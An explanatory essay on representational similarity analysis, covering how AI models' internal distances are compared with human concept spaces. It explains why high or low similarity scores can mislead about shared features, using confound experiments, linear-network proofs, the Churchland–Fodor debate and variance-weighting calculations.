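# When geometric similarity between AI models and human concept spaces misleads

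## How second-order similarity is measured and what it is taken to show

Researchers who want to know whether an AI model has the same concepts as people often compare distances. They pick a set of items, such as the words "dog", "wolf", "car" and "truck", measure how far apart the items lie inside the model, measure how much people think they differ, and correlate the two sets of numbers. Whether a high correlation shows that the model and the people share concepts depends on where the distances come from and on what "sharing concepts" means.

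This procedure is usually called representational similarity analysis (RSA). It measures second-order similarity, which is agreement between two systems' tables of distances. A first-order comparison would test whether the model's internal state for "dog" resembles a person's internal state for "dog". In RSA, researchers instead compare relations among items, for example by checking whether "dog" is close to "wolf" and far from "truck" both in the model and for people.

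### Distances inside a model

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. When the network processes an input, each unit takes on a number, called its activation. The list of activations in one layer, called an activation vector, is the model's representation of the input at that layer. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe brains in the same terms. Each neuron is one axis of a space, and each pattern of activity is a point in that space. Inputs that produce similar patterns correspond to points that lie close together. The arrangement of the points is the geometry of the representation.

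A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and produces a vector for every token at every layer, so researchers have to select and combine vectors to get one per concept. Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*, compared ten models with brain scans of people who had read 180 concept words. In one condition, they gave the models six sentences containing each word. They kept only the vectors for the word itself, averaged them if the word spanned several tokens, and then averaged over the six sentences. For most of the models, this produced one vector per concept at each layer.

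Some researchers measure similarity from a model's answers instead of its activations. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked each of 77 language models about 35,000 questions of the form "which of these two items is most similar to this third one?" They used each model's answers to place 128 concepts in a 30-dimensional space. Their reason was that no general method exists for telling which parts of a model carry its knowledge of concepts, so it is hard to compare activations fairly across model families. The distances between concepts in this space need not match the distances between the model's activation vectors.

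An intermediate method is to simulate a similarity task using a neural network's activations. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* did this for 20 million sets of three objects. In each set, it counted the two objects whose activation vectors had the largest dot product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) as the most similar pair.

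### Distances between human concepts

A human concept space is an arrangement of concepts in which distance represents perceived difference. Researchers usually have to build it from behavior, using people's judgments or ratings.

The simplest approach is to have people rate how different two items are, one pair at a time. A set of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four items need six ratings, 100 items need 4,950, and 1,854 items need about 1.7 million, not counting repeat ratings used as checks. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster variant in which participants arrange many items at once, placing similar items close together. Each arrangement covers only part of the set, so researchers rescale the partial results against the pairs they have in common and then average them.

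Another popular approach is the odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three items and picks the one least similar to the others. The third item provides a context for comparing the other two. For example, a dog and a wolf clearly belong together when the third item is a car, but when it is a cat, many people would probably pick the wolf as the odd one out, because dogs and cats are both pets.

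Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) describe the largest collection of this kind in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. They gathered 4.70 million odd-one-out choices from 12,340 people, using 1,854 everyday objects. These choices cover less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible sets of three objects.

The two main ways to turn such choices into distances are counting them and fitting a statistical model to them. In *From photos to sketches*, which uses counting, the similarity of two objects is the share of trials containing both in which participants rejected the third object. Counting works well for small sets, but it needs many trials for every pair. Hebart and colleagues instead fitted a model that gives each object a position on a number of dimensions and adjusts the positions until they predict people's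 choices. Distances can then be calculated from the positions, even for pairs that no participant saw together. The fitted space had 66 dimensions, and most people could probably name many of them, such as one related to plants and another related to desserts.

The concept space from Hebart and colleagues predicted about 64% of people's choices, where guessing would get 33%. Because participants disagreed with each other, the best possible score was roughly 68%, so the space came close to that limit. But when the same person saw the same three objects again, the two choices matched about 86% of the time. Memory may have helped, since the repeats came after only 16 to 20 other trials. People agreed with themselves much more than with each other. A human concept space of this kind is an average over thousands of people, and any one person's space may differ from it quite a bit.

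Researchers can also have people rate items on named scales, such as size or pleasantness. The average ratings for each item form a short vector, and the distances between these vectors define the space. This takes relatively little work, because the number of ratings grows with the number of items rather than the number of pairs. But the researcher decides in advance which properties can matter. On scales for size, weight and furriness, a wolf and a large dog will get nearly identical ratings, even if people find the wolf much more frightening.

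### RSA step by step

With a source of distances for each system, the procedure itself is short.

The researcher first chooses the items, which have to be the same for both systems. The result applies only to these items. Studdiford and colleagues, for example, picked their 128 concepts to vary in familiarity, artificiality, animacy and size.

Next comes the distance between every pair of items, separately in each system. For activation vectors a common choice is the cosine distance:

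d(i, j) = 1 − (xᵢ · xⱼ) / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors for items i and j, the dot is their dot product, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. The distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Using a different distance measure can change the final score. The distances go into a dissimilarity matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each item.

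The researcher then takes one triangle of each matrix, meaning the entries on one side of the diagonal. The other triangle repeats the same numbers, because the distance from dog to wolf is the same as the distance from wolf to dog. The researcher also leaves out the diagonal, which holds only zeros because each item is at distance zero from itself. Those zeros would match in any two matrices and inflate the correlation. This leaves one distance per pair of items, or 16,110 distances for the 180 words in the brain-scan study.

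Finally, the researcher correlates the two lists of distances, usually with Spearman's correlation, which uses only their rank order. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) explains that this is safer than an ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which assumes a linear relationship between the two sets of distances. There is rarely a good reason to expect one, since a pair that people rate as twice as different as another need not be twice as far apart in a network. To check the result against chance, researchers commonly use a label permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the item labels in one of the matrices and recomputes the correlation.

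Suppose the items are dog, wolf, car and truck, which form six pairs. The table ranks these pairs by distance for an imaginary model and an imaginary group of people, with 1 for the closest pair and 6 for the farthest.

| Pair | Model's rank | People's rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| dog–car | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| dog–truck | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
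| wolf–car | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| wolf–truck | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| car–truck | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6S / (m(m² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences and m is the number of pairs. Here S is 4 and m is 6, so the correlation is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89.

This score is high because both systems put the two animals close together and the two vehicles close together, and both put dog and truck farthest apart. They differ only in two swaps between neighboring ranks. The score also depends on the formula, even when the data are the same. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, compares each pair of entries in the table and checks whether both systems put them in the same order. They agree in 13 of the 15 comparisons and disagree in 2, which gives (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73.

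Two other common scores in this field are centered kernel alignment (CKA) and nearest-neighbor overlap. CKA compares the two systems' matrices of dot products between items' centered vectors, instead of the distances between items. Nearest-neighbor overlap is the share of each item's k closest items that the two systems have in common. With k = 1, it is 100% in this example because every item has the same closest neighbor in both systems.

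### Where the idea came from

The idea behind RSA is older than the method. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman addressed the philosophical question of how something inside a head can stand for a thing outside it. They proposed that the relations among internal representations match the relations among the things represented, and they called this match a second-order isomorphism. The representation of a square is not itself square, for example, but it should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a flash of light or a taste. One traditional answer had been first-order resemblance, in which the representation itself is like the object. *Renewing the respect for similarity* argues that this only postpones the problem, since something would still have to interpret the inner copy.

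Edelman (1998), in *Representation is representation of similarities*, turned the proposal into a theory of vision. On this theory, the visual system has a small number of modules, each tuned to a reference shape. It represents a new shape by how strongly each module responds, which measures how similar the shape is to that module's reference. The system can then tell shapes apart and group them without rebuilding their geometry part by part.

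Ten years later Kriegeskorte and colleagues turned the idea into a practical tool for neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). A brain scanner records activity in voxels, which are small blocks of tissue, while a computer model has units, and there is usually no obvious way to match units to voxels. The same problem arises when comparing two people's brains, different species, or different kinds of recording. Their method avoids the matching by comparing dissimilarity matrices instead. They tried it on visual objects, relating activity in two visual areas of the human brain to a range of computational models.

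Kriegeskorte and Kievit call this the "representational dissimilarity trick", and it is the main reason for the method's appeal. An activation vector with thousands of entries can't be compared entry by entry with a handful of ratings on seven-point scales. But activations and ratings for the same set of items each give a table of distances between those items, and the two tables have the same size. Renumbering a network's units doesn't change the distances, so their order doesn't matter.

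Another way to compare a model with the brain is to train a mapping that predicts brain activity from the model's activations. This usually gives higher scores than RSA, but Bavaresco and colleagues point out that it becomes hard to tell how much of the score comes from the model's features and how much from training the mapping. Basic RSA avoids this problem because it involves no fitting. As a result, RSA has spread widely. *The topology of representational geometry* reports that other works have cited the 2008 paper more than 3,300 times, and van den Bosch and colleagues list comparisons across species, age groups and types of measurement.

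### Four claims a score can support

What does a correlation of 0.89 show? People use scores like this to support at least four different claims, and each one says more than the one before it:

1. The two sets of distances are related beyond chance.
2. The overall geometry of the two systems is similar.
3. The two systems encode the same features, where a feature is a property of the inputs such as size, animacy or pleasantness.
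4. The two systems use those features in the same way.

The claim that two spaces are related beyond chance is modest, because with thousands of distances even a weak correlation can be statistically significant. In the study by Bavaresco and colleagues, the models' correlations with brain activity were only low to moderate when the words came in sentences, yet all differed significantly from zero.

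Geometric similarity is a matter of degree, and claims about it extend beyond the items tested. A researcher who tests dog, wolf, car and truck and concludes that a model's geometry is like people's expects the match to hold for other animals and vehicles, and for many other things. Schütt and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, therefore treat the items as a sample from a larger population and resample them to estimate how much a score would vary with new items.

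Similar distances don't show that people and a model rely on the same features, because the distance matrices don't record why two items are close. People may put dog near wolf because both are animals, while a model may do so because the two words appear in similar sentences. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) write in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that the method leaves open which features of the items produce the geometry in each system.

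Two systems that encode the same feature may use it differently. Suppose both the model and the people encode whether something is alive. People use this to work out that a dog needs food and a truck doesn't. The model might use it for the same purpose, or only to choose between "who" and "which", or not at all. Van den Bosch and colleagues note that representing something would imply that a system uses the activity patterns in some computation, or at least that the patterns carry information about the items. They add that researchers can compare the patterns whether or not this is so. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) likewise warns that the similarity between two systems' representations may not match the similarity between their computations.

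In ordinary use, "sharing concepts" means claims 3 and 4. If two people share the concept of a dog, we expect them to recognize dogs by mostly the same properties and to draw mostly the same conclusions when they learn that something is a dog. We would not normally say they shared the concept merely because both rated dogs as more similar to wolves than to trucks.

Published papers often draw conclusions this strong. Dujmović and colleagues quote two examples from research on vision. Cichy and colleagues found that the distances in an object-recognition network corresponded to those in human brain activity, and concluded that the brain's hierarchy of visual representations arises from the demands of categorizing objects. Kriegeskorte concluded that such networks learn internal representations "highly similar" to those in a high-level visual area of the primate brain, while granting that the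 learning algorithms may differ. Dujmović and colleagues add that many authors use "similar representations" as shorthand for "similar representational geometries", but readers can easily miss the difference.

Holists about mental representation hold that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations in the same system, not from its connection to things in the world. If they are right, the gap between geometry and concepts mostly disappears. Two systems with the same relational distances would have similar representations by definition, and a strong enough case for claim 2 would settle the matter. Dujmović and colleagues think most psychologists and neuroscientists implicitly take the opposite view. They also argue that even a holist should be careful with RSA, because the match between two systems can change depending on which items the researcher tests. Holism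 also leaves out questions that people who study minds and brains usually want answered, such as whether a visual system recognizes an object by its shape or by the way its surface reflects light.

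## How different features can produce the same distances

The step from similar distances to shared features is an inference, and it is easier to judge when written out in full:

1. For some set of items, a model's distances correlate strongly with people's.
2. Each system's distances come from the features it encodes.
3. Two systems that encode different features would almost certainly give different distances.
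4. So the model and the people encode the same features.

Line 1 is a measurement, and line 2 is true almost by definition. Line 3 is the problem, because a dissimilarity matrix doesn't record why two items are close, so quite different features can produce the same matrix.

Suppose one system encodes only whether a thing has fur, and another encodes only whether it has wheels. Both put a distance of 0 between dog and wolf, 0 between car and truck, and 1 between either animal and either vehicle. The correlation between the two distance matrices is 1, although the systems have no feature in common. A snake has neither fur nor wheels, so the fur system groups it with the vehicles and the wheels system groups it with the animals. Adding it to the set lowers the correlation to 0.17 over the ten pairs.

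This example shows two effects that Dujmović and colleagues have named. A mimic effect occurs when two systems that process their inputs in very different ways end up with similar geometries. A modulation effect occurs when the score for the same two systems rises or falls with the choice of items. They attribute both to second-order confounds. An ordinary confound only has to predict which category an item belongs to. A second-order confound also has to reproduce the distances between categories, so that categories close together on one feature are also close together on the other. Such a match may seem unlikely to occur by chance, and most of their paper examines whether it is.

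### From two formulas to human brain scans

Their first study uses imaginary objects described by two numbers each, so that every object is a point on a plane. It compares two systems whose formulas are known exactly. One is a radial-basis kernel, which scores the similarity of two points by the straight-line distance between them:

k₁(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The score is 1 for identical points and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on σ. The other is a cosine kernel, which depends only on the directions of the two points as seen from the origin:

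k₂(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The two kernels are mathematically very different. The radial-basis kernel in effect moves each point into a space with infinitely many dimensions, while the cosine kernel in effect slides each point toward or away from the origin until it sits on a circle of radius 1.

The researchers sampled 50 birds and 50 bicycles from an imaginary world, with one category scattered around the point (1, 8) and the other around (8, 1). The cluster centers are 9.9 units apart, and their directions from the origin differ by about 76 degrees. Objects of the same kind are therefore close together and lie in similar directions, while a bird and a bicycle are far apart and lie in different directions, so the two kernels gave highly correlated matrices. The researchers then sampled dogs and airplanes from the same world, with clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centers are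 also 9.9 units apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so the cosine kernel can hardly separate the categories. The correlation between the matrices was low, although neither kernel's formula had changed.

This shows that line 3 can fail, but the researchers chose the formulas and data for that purpose. Real networks have thousands of units and process photographs, and accidental matches might become rarer as the number of categories grows.

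The second study therefore uses trained networks. Dujmović and colleagues trained VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, to sort the photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten categories, such as dogs and airplanes. They trained further copies on the same photographs with a single pixel added. The pixel's location depended on the category, so a network could get every answer right from the pixel alone, and these networks learned to do so. They sorted test images perfectly when the pixel was present and did no better than about chance when it was absent. The normally trained network did equally well either way, so it was ignoring the pixel.

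The conditions differed in where the pixels were placed. In the "positive" condition, a search algorithm moved the ten locations until the distances between them correlated above 0.90 with the normal network's distances between the ten categories. If the normal network put dogs near cats, the dog pixel ended up near the cat pixel. In a second condition, the pixel distances were unrelated to the normal network's distances, and in a third, they were negatively correlated with them. The researchers used ten placements for each condition and compared a late layer of the networks on 50 test images.

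When the test images contained the pixels, networks in the positive condition scored about as high against the normal network as two normally trained networks score against each other. Networks with unrelated placements scored much lower, and those with opposite placements lower still. Without the pixels, scores were low in all three conditions. The location of the pixels affected the scores, which it should not have done if the networks had learned similar representations and differed only in the final step that turns a representation into a category.

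The third study used as its target other researchers' recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a high-level visual area, of two macaque monkeys looking at 3,200 images from eight categories. Dujmović and colleagues added a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels to each image, because networks struggled to learn from a single pixel with so few images. They placed the patches to match the monkeys' category distances, to be unrelated to them, or to oppose them. They trained the patch networks from scratch so that features learned earlier from photographs could not explain the result.

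Networks that relied on well-placed patches matched the monkeys' geometry as closely as a network trained on ordinary photographs. The supplement to the preprint's 2022 version, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, reports no significant difference between them (p = 0.38). That test used only 28 distances, between eight categories, and finding no difference doesn't prove that the scores are equal. But when the supplement repeats the analysis with all 3,200 images, the patch networks score higher than the normal one.

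In the studies so far, a search algorithm with access to the answer placed the pixels. Natural confounds don't arise this way, which is why the fourth study matters most. It uses 92 images that Kriegeskorte and colleagues had shown to people in a brain scanner in 2008. The images fall into six categories: human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, natural objects and artificial objects. These categories form a hierarchy that separates living things from objects, with finer divisions within each group.

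The researchers now placed the pixels by hand, using only this hierarchy, and not the brain data, to choose locations. In one arrangement, pixels for objects went near the top of the image and pixels for living things near the bottom, with humans on the left and animals on the right. Averaged over five such arrangements, the pixel networks matched the geometry of human IT cortex as well as a normally trained network did (p = 0.65 for the difference). Networks with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower.

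This makes the coincidence much less surprising. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, color, texture and the backgrounds people photograph them against, and they differ from ships in all of these. Any feature that roughly follows the hierarchy will give roughly the same distances between categories. A network that relied on texture could therefore match a brain that relied on shape, even if nobody designed it to.

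Against line 3, this shows that the match between a normal network and human IT cortex is no better than a trivial feature can achieve on the same images, but not that the network relies on a trivial feature. Dujmović and colleagues write that the mistaken inference is "not just possible but also probable", which is stronger than their evidence supports. In their section on limitations, they grant that their findings can't establish whether such confounds drive any published result. The analogy is also imperfect, because the people and monkeys saw the images without added pixels. The pixel stands in for a natural feature that would have been visible to both systems, and nobody has yet identified that feature.

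Standard statistical precautions don't help much here. Researchers often check a result on data they held back, but a confound that runs through the whole image collection is also in the held-back part. They can balance the items for a confound or subtract its influence, but only if they know what it is, and a photograph has too many features for anyone to list them all.

The paper's main conclusion has stayed the same through several versions. In the 2022 version, Dujmović and colleagues reported the same four studies and quoted an older warning by the neuroscientist James Haxby and colleagues that RSA can't establish whether two people's brains respond to the same features. In a later workshop version, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2024) argued that second-order confounds probably exist in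 the datasets behind current research. They also wrote that networks with high RSA scores fail to account for most psychological findings about human vision.

Another way to test line 3 is model recovery, which measures how often a researcher would pick the wrong system if the right one were among the candidates. Researchers generate artificial judgments from one of several networks, then check whether the usual scoring procedure identifies that network. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) did this for similarity choices among sets of three items. The procedure picked the right network less than 80% of the time, even with millions of choices. In these evaluations, researchers first adjust each network to fit the judgments, so the figure doesn't carry over to basic RSA, which involves no fitting. But the result shows that even a large amount of data doesn't always reveal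 the right model.

### Systems that agree and still get a low score

In the examples so far, the score is high even though the systems differ. The score can also be low when the systems are alike. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out exactly when this happens for a simple kind of network.

Their network has two layers and is linear, meaning that it only multiplies its input by tables of weights. For an input x the output is

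ŷ = W₂W₁x

where W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it. The hidden layer's representation of x is W₁x, and this is what a researcher would use for RSA. Now take any matrix Q that has an inverse. Replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output is the same as before for every possible input, because Q⁻¹ undoes Q. But the matrix of dot products between the items' hidden representations changes from

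XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X to XᵀW₁ᵀQᵀQW₁X

where the columns of X are the inputs. The two are guaranteed to be equal if Q is a rotation or a reflection, since QᵀQ is then the identity matrix. For most other choices of Q they differ.

Take a hidden layer with one unit for "alive" and one for "heavy". A dog is (1, 0), a truck is (0, 1) and a horse is (1, 1). The horse is at distance 1 from both the dog and the truck. Now triple the activation of the "alive" unit and divide the weights that read from it by three. The outputs stay exactly the same, but the horse is now at distance 1 from the dog and 3 from the truck. The network has the same features as before and uses them for the same purpose. Only the scale of one unit has changed, and the distances changed with it. (Features that simply vary by different amounts cause a similar problem.)

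Braun and colleagues describe the full set of weights that solve a given task with the least possible error, and show that these solutions can have very different hidden representations. In one task, a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve this task perfectly while the hidden representations of the items, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. The network's similarity matrix has plenty of structure, but none of it reflects the hierarchy. Two networks can also have identical hidden representations and compute different functions, because they can differ only in the weights applied to the hidden layer.

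RSA does become informative for two families of solutions:

- Minimum weight-norm solutions, which solve the task with the smallest total of squared weights, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖².
- Minimum representation-norm solutions, which solve it with the smallest total of squared hidden activations and squared output weights, ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖².

In both families, the task and the training data fully determine the similarity matrix, so two networks from the same family that learned the same task have the same matrix even if their weights differ. Making the overall map W₂W₁ as small as possible doesn't guarantee this, because the map can still be split between the layers in different ways. The two families generally have different matrices for the same task, since one matrix reflects only the structure of the correct answers and the other also reflects the statistics of the inputs. A minimum weight-norm network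 and a minimum representation-norm network can therefore compute the same function and still get an imperfect similarity score.

Braun and colleagues prove that neither low error on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs is enough to push a real network into one of these families. Robustness to noise in the weights does favor one kind of solution, because only minimum representation-norm solutions minimize the expected error when the weights themselves fluctuate. Synapses in a brain do fluctuate, and many methods for training artificial networks favor small weights, so there is some reason to expect the informative kind of solution in both brains and artificial networks. Braun and colleagues treat this as a bias that may or may not be present, and they say that researchers who rely on it need to justify it.

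The proofs cover only two-layer linear networks. For networks with a nonlinear step, the paper gives demonstrations instead. In one, the researchers trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden layer until the representations of 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same digit as before. The reshaping took deliberate optimization, like the pixel placements in the second and third studies above, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces anything similar.

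Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, studied inputs with a symmetry, where many different representations serve a network equally well. They found that standard training can produce a sparse code that keeps drifting, and that the similarity matrix drifts with it. This also happened in networks trained to encode images. A researcher who compared one of these networks at two different times could find that its geometry had changed even though its function had not.

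A similarity score, high or low, is therefore weak evidence of whether two systems share features.

### Can a position in a space fix a meaning?

Philosophers argued about a version of this inference in the 1990s. Paul Churchland, inspired by neural networks, proposed that concepts are positions in a brain's space of activation patterns, and that the closer two concepts are in that space, the more similar their meanings. This view became known as state-space semantics.

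Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore replied that closeness only makes sense within a single space. No two brains have the same neurons with the same connections, so we need another criterion for when two people's spaces count as the same. The spaces would need the same dimensions, and the dimensions would have to stand for the same properties. But whether two dimensions stand for the same property is a question about sameness of meaning, which the theory was supposed to explain.

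Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed that two points in different spaces represent the same thing if they stand in the same distance relations to the other points around them, even if the spaces' dimensions differ in number and meaning. They developed the idea further in a journal article in 2000. To measure how similar the distance relations were, they correlated the two sets of distances, which is essentially what RSA does today.

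In one experiment, small networks learned to sort 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Different networks received the samples in different formats, by analogy with species that have different sense organs. Three of the formats recorded how much light the sample reflected at 12 wavelengths. The fourth was the sample's number in the list, which carried some information because the list was sorted by color. The distances between samples at the hidden layer had correlations above 0.87 for networks with the same format and above 0.8 for networks with different light-based formats. Correlations were somewhat lower when a list-number network was paired with a light-based one.

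Some of this agreement existed before training, because two of the light-based formats were already almost perfectly correlated. The networks also all had to produce the same five labels, which pulls samples with the same label together whatever the input looks like. The list-number networks had no information about light, only about places in a list, yet their geometry resembled that of networks trained on reflected light. Laakso and Cottrell took results like these as evidence of similar internal representations, but given the pixel studies, these results could just as well be an early mimic effect.

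Churchland called the method a decisive answer to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, thought it missed the point because Churchland had confused two kinds of space. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, and a position is defined by how active each one is, while the dimensions of a semantic space are properties, and a position is defined by the degree to which a thing has each one. Finding corresponding regions in two neural spaces may show that two brain states are alike as brain states, but a further argument is needed to show that they are alike in meaning, and Fodor and Lepore saw none.

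*Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* illustrates this concern with two people who think about dogs. One places a dog on the dimensions of size (small) and speed (medium). The other places it on usefulness (small) and furriness (medium). The dog has the same position in both spaces, (small, medium), but the two people represent dogs in different ways.

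Fodor and Lepore argue that similarity, unlike identity, is always similarity in some respect, and that it can matter which. A landscape with a tiger in it may look much like the same landscape without one, but a large part of a mind's function is to notice such differences. They ask what determines which respects a similarity space uses, and what makes a given dimension stand for redness, say, and not for something else. The position of redness in the space can't explain this, because the space already uses redness as one of its axes. Churchland answered that dimensions get their meaning from causal contact with the world. Fodor and Lepore reply that if causal contact with red things gives the redness dimension its meaning, then causal contact with dogs could do the same for the concept of a dog, and positions in the space would not be needed to explain what the concept means.

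Fodor and Lepore also think that measuring the similarity between people's concepts becomes arbitrary once the dimensions or their weights differ. Suppose two people both consider how well read someone is when they think about philosophers and engineers. One thinks it matters for philosophers and hardly at all for engineers, and the other thinks the reverse. Fodor and Lepore see no principled way to say how similar their concepts of an engineer are. RSA does return a number, but it depends on how the researcher chose to calculate distances, and it doesn't show which weighting the two people would need to share.

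### Matching spaces without labels

A simpler objection is that very different things can share the same structure. The mathematician Max Newman raised it in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know the physical world only by its structure. Newman replied that any collection with enough members has any structure you like, if you can choose the relations freely. Researchers measure the distances in a model rather than choosing them, but when there are few items, many different sets of features can still produce the same distances.

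In the imaginary example with dog, wolf, car and truck, a wrong pairing of the model's items with people's items fits better than the correct one. The correct pairing gave a correlation of 0.89. If we instead pair the model's dog with people's truck, its wolf with their car, its car with their wolf and its truck with their dog, the correlation is exactly 1. The model's closest pair, dog and wolf, now matches people's closest pair, car and truck, and the other five pairs also match in rank. If relations among concepts were all that fixed their meaning, the best translation of the model's "dog" would be "truck".

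Churchland's side can best reply that people have far more than four concepts. Four items allow only 24 pairings, so it isn't surprising that a wrong one fits. With 93 items there are about 10¹⁴⁴ pairings, and if the structure is irregular, very few of them will fit even roughly. Having many items isn't enough without that irregularity. Twelve hues spaced evenly around a circle can be rotated by any number of steps, or flipped over, without changing any distances, so 24 pairings fit perfectly. The colors people see are arranged less regularly. For example, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so a rotation that swaps the two changes their distances to white and black.

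This reply can be tested, by hiding the labels and trying to recover them from the distances. Laakso and Cottrell assumed that the researcher knows which point belongs to which item, and so does ordinary RSA. Unsupervised matching drops this assumption. A program receives the two dissimilarity matrices and searches for the pairing π that makes

Σ (D₁(i, j) − D₂(π(i), π(j)))²

as small as possible, where the sum runs over all pairs of items. In practice the program usually starts from partial pairings, in which one item can be spread over several others, because trying every complete pairing would take too long. Only afterwards does the researcher reveal the labels and count how many items found their proper partner.

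Kawakita and colleagues (2024) did this for color in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures of humans and large language models*. They compared similarity judgments of 93 colors from people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The judgments of people with typical color vision aligned very well with GPT-4's and less well with GPT-3.5's.

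A result like this is much harder to get than a high correlation. A correlation can be high just because both systems separate the reds from the blues, even if they arrange the reds completely differently. Matching requires the finer structure to agree too. It would probably have exposed the pixel networks in the fourth study. Every human face in that study had its pixel in the same place, so the pixel couldn't distinguish one face from another, and a program could at best have matched faces with faces, without telling which was which. The color result also answers part of the philosophical complaint by showing that, for some real sets of concepts, the relations are enough to identify each item, or nearly so.

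But a researcher who runs ordinary RSA already knows the correct pairing, and knowing it doesn't reveal which features produced the distances. Recovering that pairing from the distances can't reveal them either. It rules out only confounds too coarse to distinguish individual items, so a confound that varies between items in a way that yields the correct pairing would go undetected.

Such a stand-in is easy to find for color. Computers store a color as three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue light on a screen. Color scientists have published formulas, such as the widely used CIELAB system, that are designed to estimate from these numbers how different two colors look. A short program that applies CIELAB, or a person blind from birth who does the same calculation by hand, would have a good chance of matching sighted people's color judgments item by item without any experience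 of color.

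## How one or two dimensions can carry the whole score

Even when two systems share a feature, and neither relies on a stand-in for it, a high score may reflect that one feature and almost nothing else. In a correlation between distance matrices, a dimension along which the items vary a lot counts for much more than its share of the variance, so one or two large dimensions can produce nearly the whole score.

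### How much each dimension counts

The effect is easiest to calculate for squared Euclidean distances, which are the squares of ordinary straight-line distances. The squared distance between items i and j is a sum with one term per dimension:

D(i, j) = Σₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)²

Here xᵢₖ is item i's position on dimension k. A correlation depends on how the distances vary from pair to pair, so a dimension whose term was the same for every pair would have no effect on it.

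Suppose positions on dimension k are normally distributed with variance vₖ and are independent of positions on the other dimensions. The difference between two randomly chosen items on that dimension then has variance 2vₖ. The square of a normal variable with mean zero and variance s has variance 2s², so the squared difference has variance 2(2vₖ)² = 8vₖ². A dimension with ten times the variance of another therefore contributes a hundred times as much to the variance of the squared distances.

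Now compare two spaces that have some dimensions in common and are otherwise unrelated. Only the common dimensions make the two distance matrices vary together. If both spaces have the same list of variances, the factor of 8 cancels, and the expected Pearson correlation between the matrices is

r = (sum of vₖ² over the shared dimensions) / (sum of vₖ² over all dimensions)

Let the two spaces share a single dimension that holds 27% of the variance in each. The other 73% is spread over 73 dimensions of 1% each, and those in one space have nothing to do with those in the other. The shared dimension contributes 0.27², or 0.0729, and the unrelated ones contribute 73 × 0.01², or 0.0073. The expected correlation is

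0.0729 / (0.0729 + 0.0073) ≈ 0.91

Nearly three quarters of the variance in each space is unrelated to anything in the other, even though most researchers would be very pleased with a score of 0.91. The score would be just as misleading if the spaces shared all 73 small dimensions and differed only in the large one. They would then have 73% of their variance in common, but the expected correlation would be 0.09. In a related result, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that two networks trained on hard tasks can have a low RSA score even if a linear mapping predicts one network's activations well from the other's.

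The calculation assumes squared distances, Pearson's correlation, independent and normally distributed dimensions, and enough randomly chosen items for the result to settle near its expected value. The normal distribution matters least. If every feature instead took one of two values, each equally often, the 8 would become a 4 and still cancel. The type of correlation matters more. With Spearman's correlation, the usual choice in RSA, the expected score in this example falls to roughly 0.7, which is still high for two spaces with 27% of their variance in common. The score falls because in about half of the pairs, the two items differ only slightly on the shared dimension, and ranking gives the order of these pairs as much influence as the order of the rest.

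The dimensions of a real network's activations aren't independent, but principal component analysis can rotate them into uncorrelated ones, called principal components, ordered from the largest variance to the smallest. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses these components to derive a formula of the same form for linear CKA. Replacing one component of a dataset with random noise of equal variance lowers the CKA score between the altered dataset and the original by that component's squared variance, divided by the sum of all the squared variances. Another score, normalized Bures similarity, falls in proportion to the variance itself. By that measure, the two example spaces would score 0.27 instead of 0.91.

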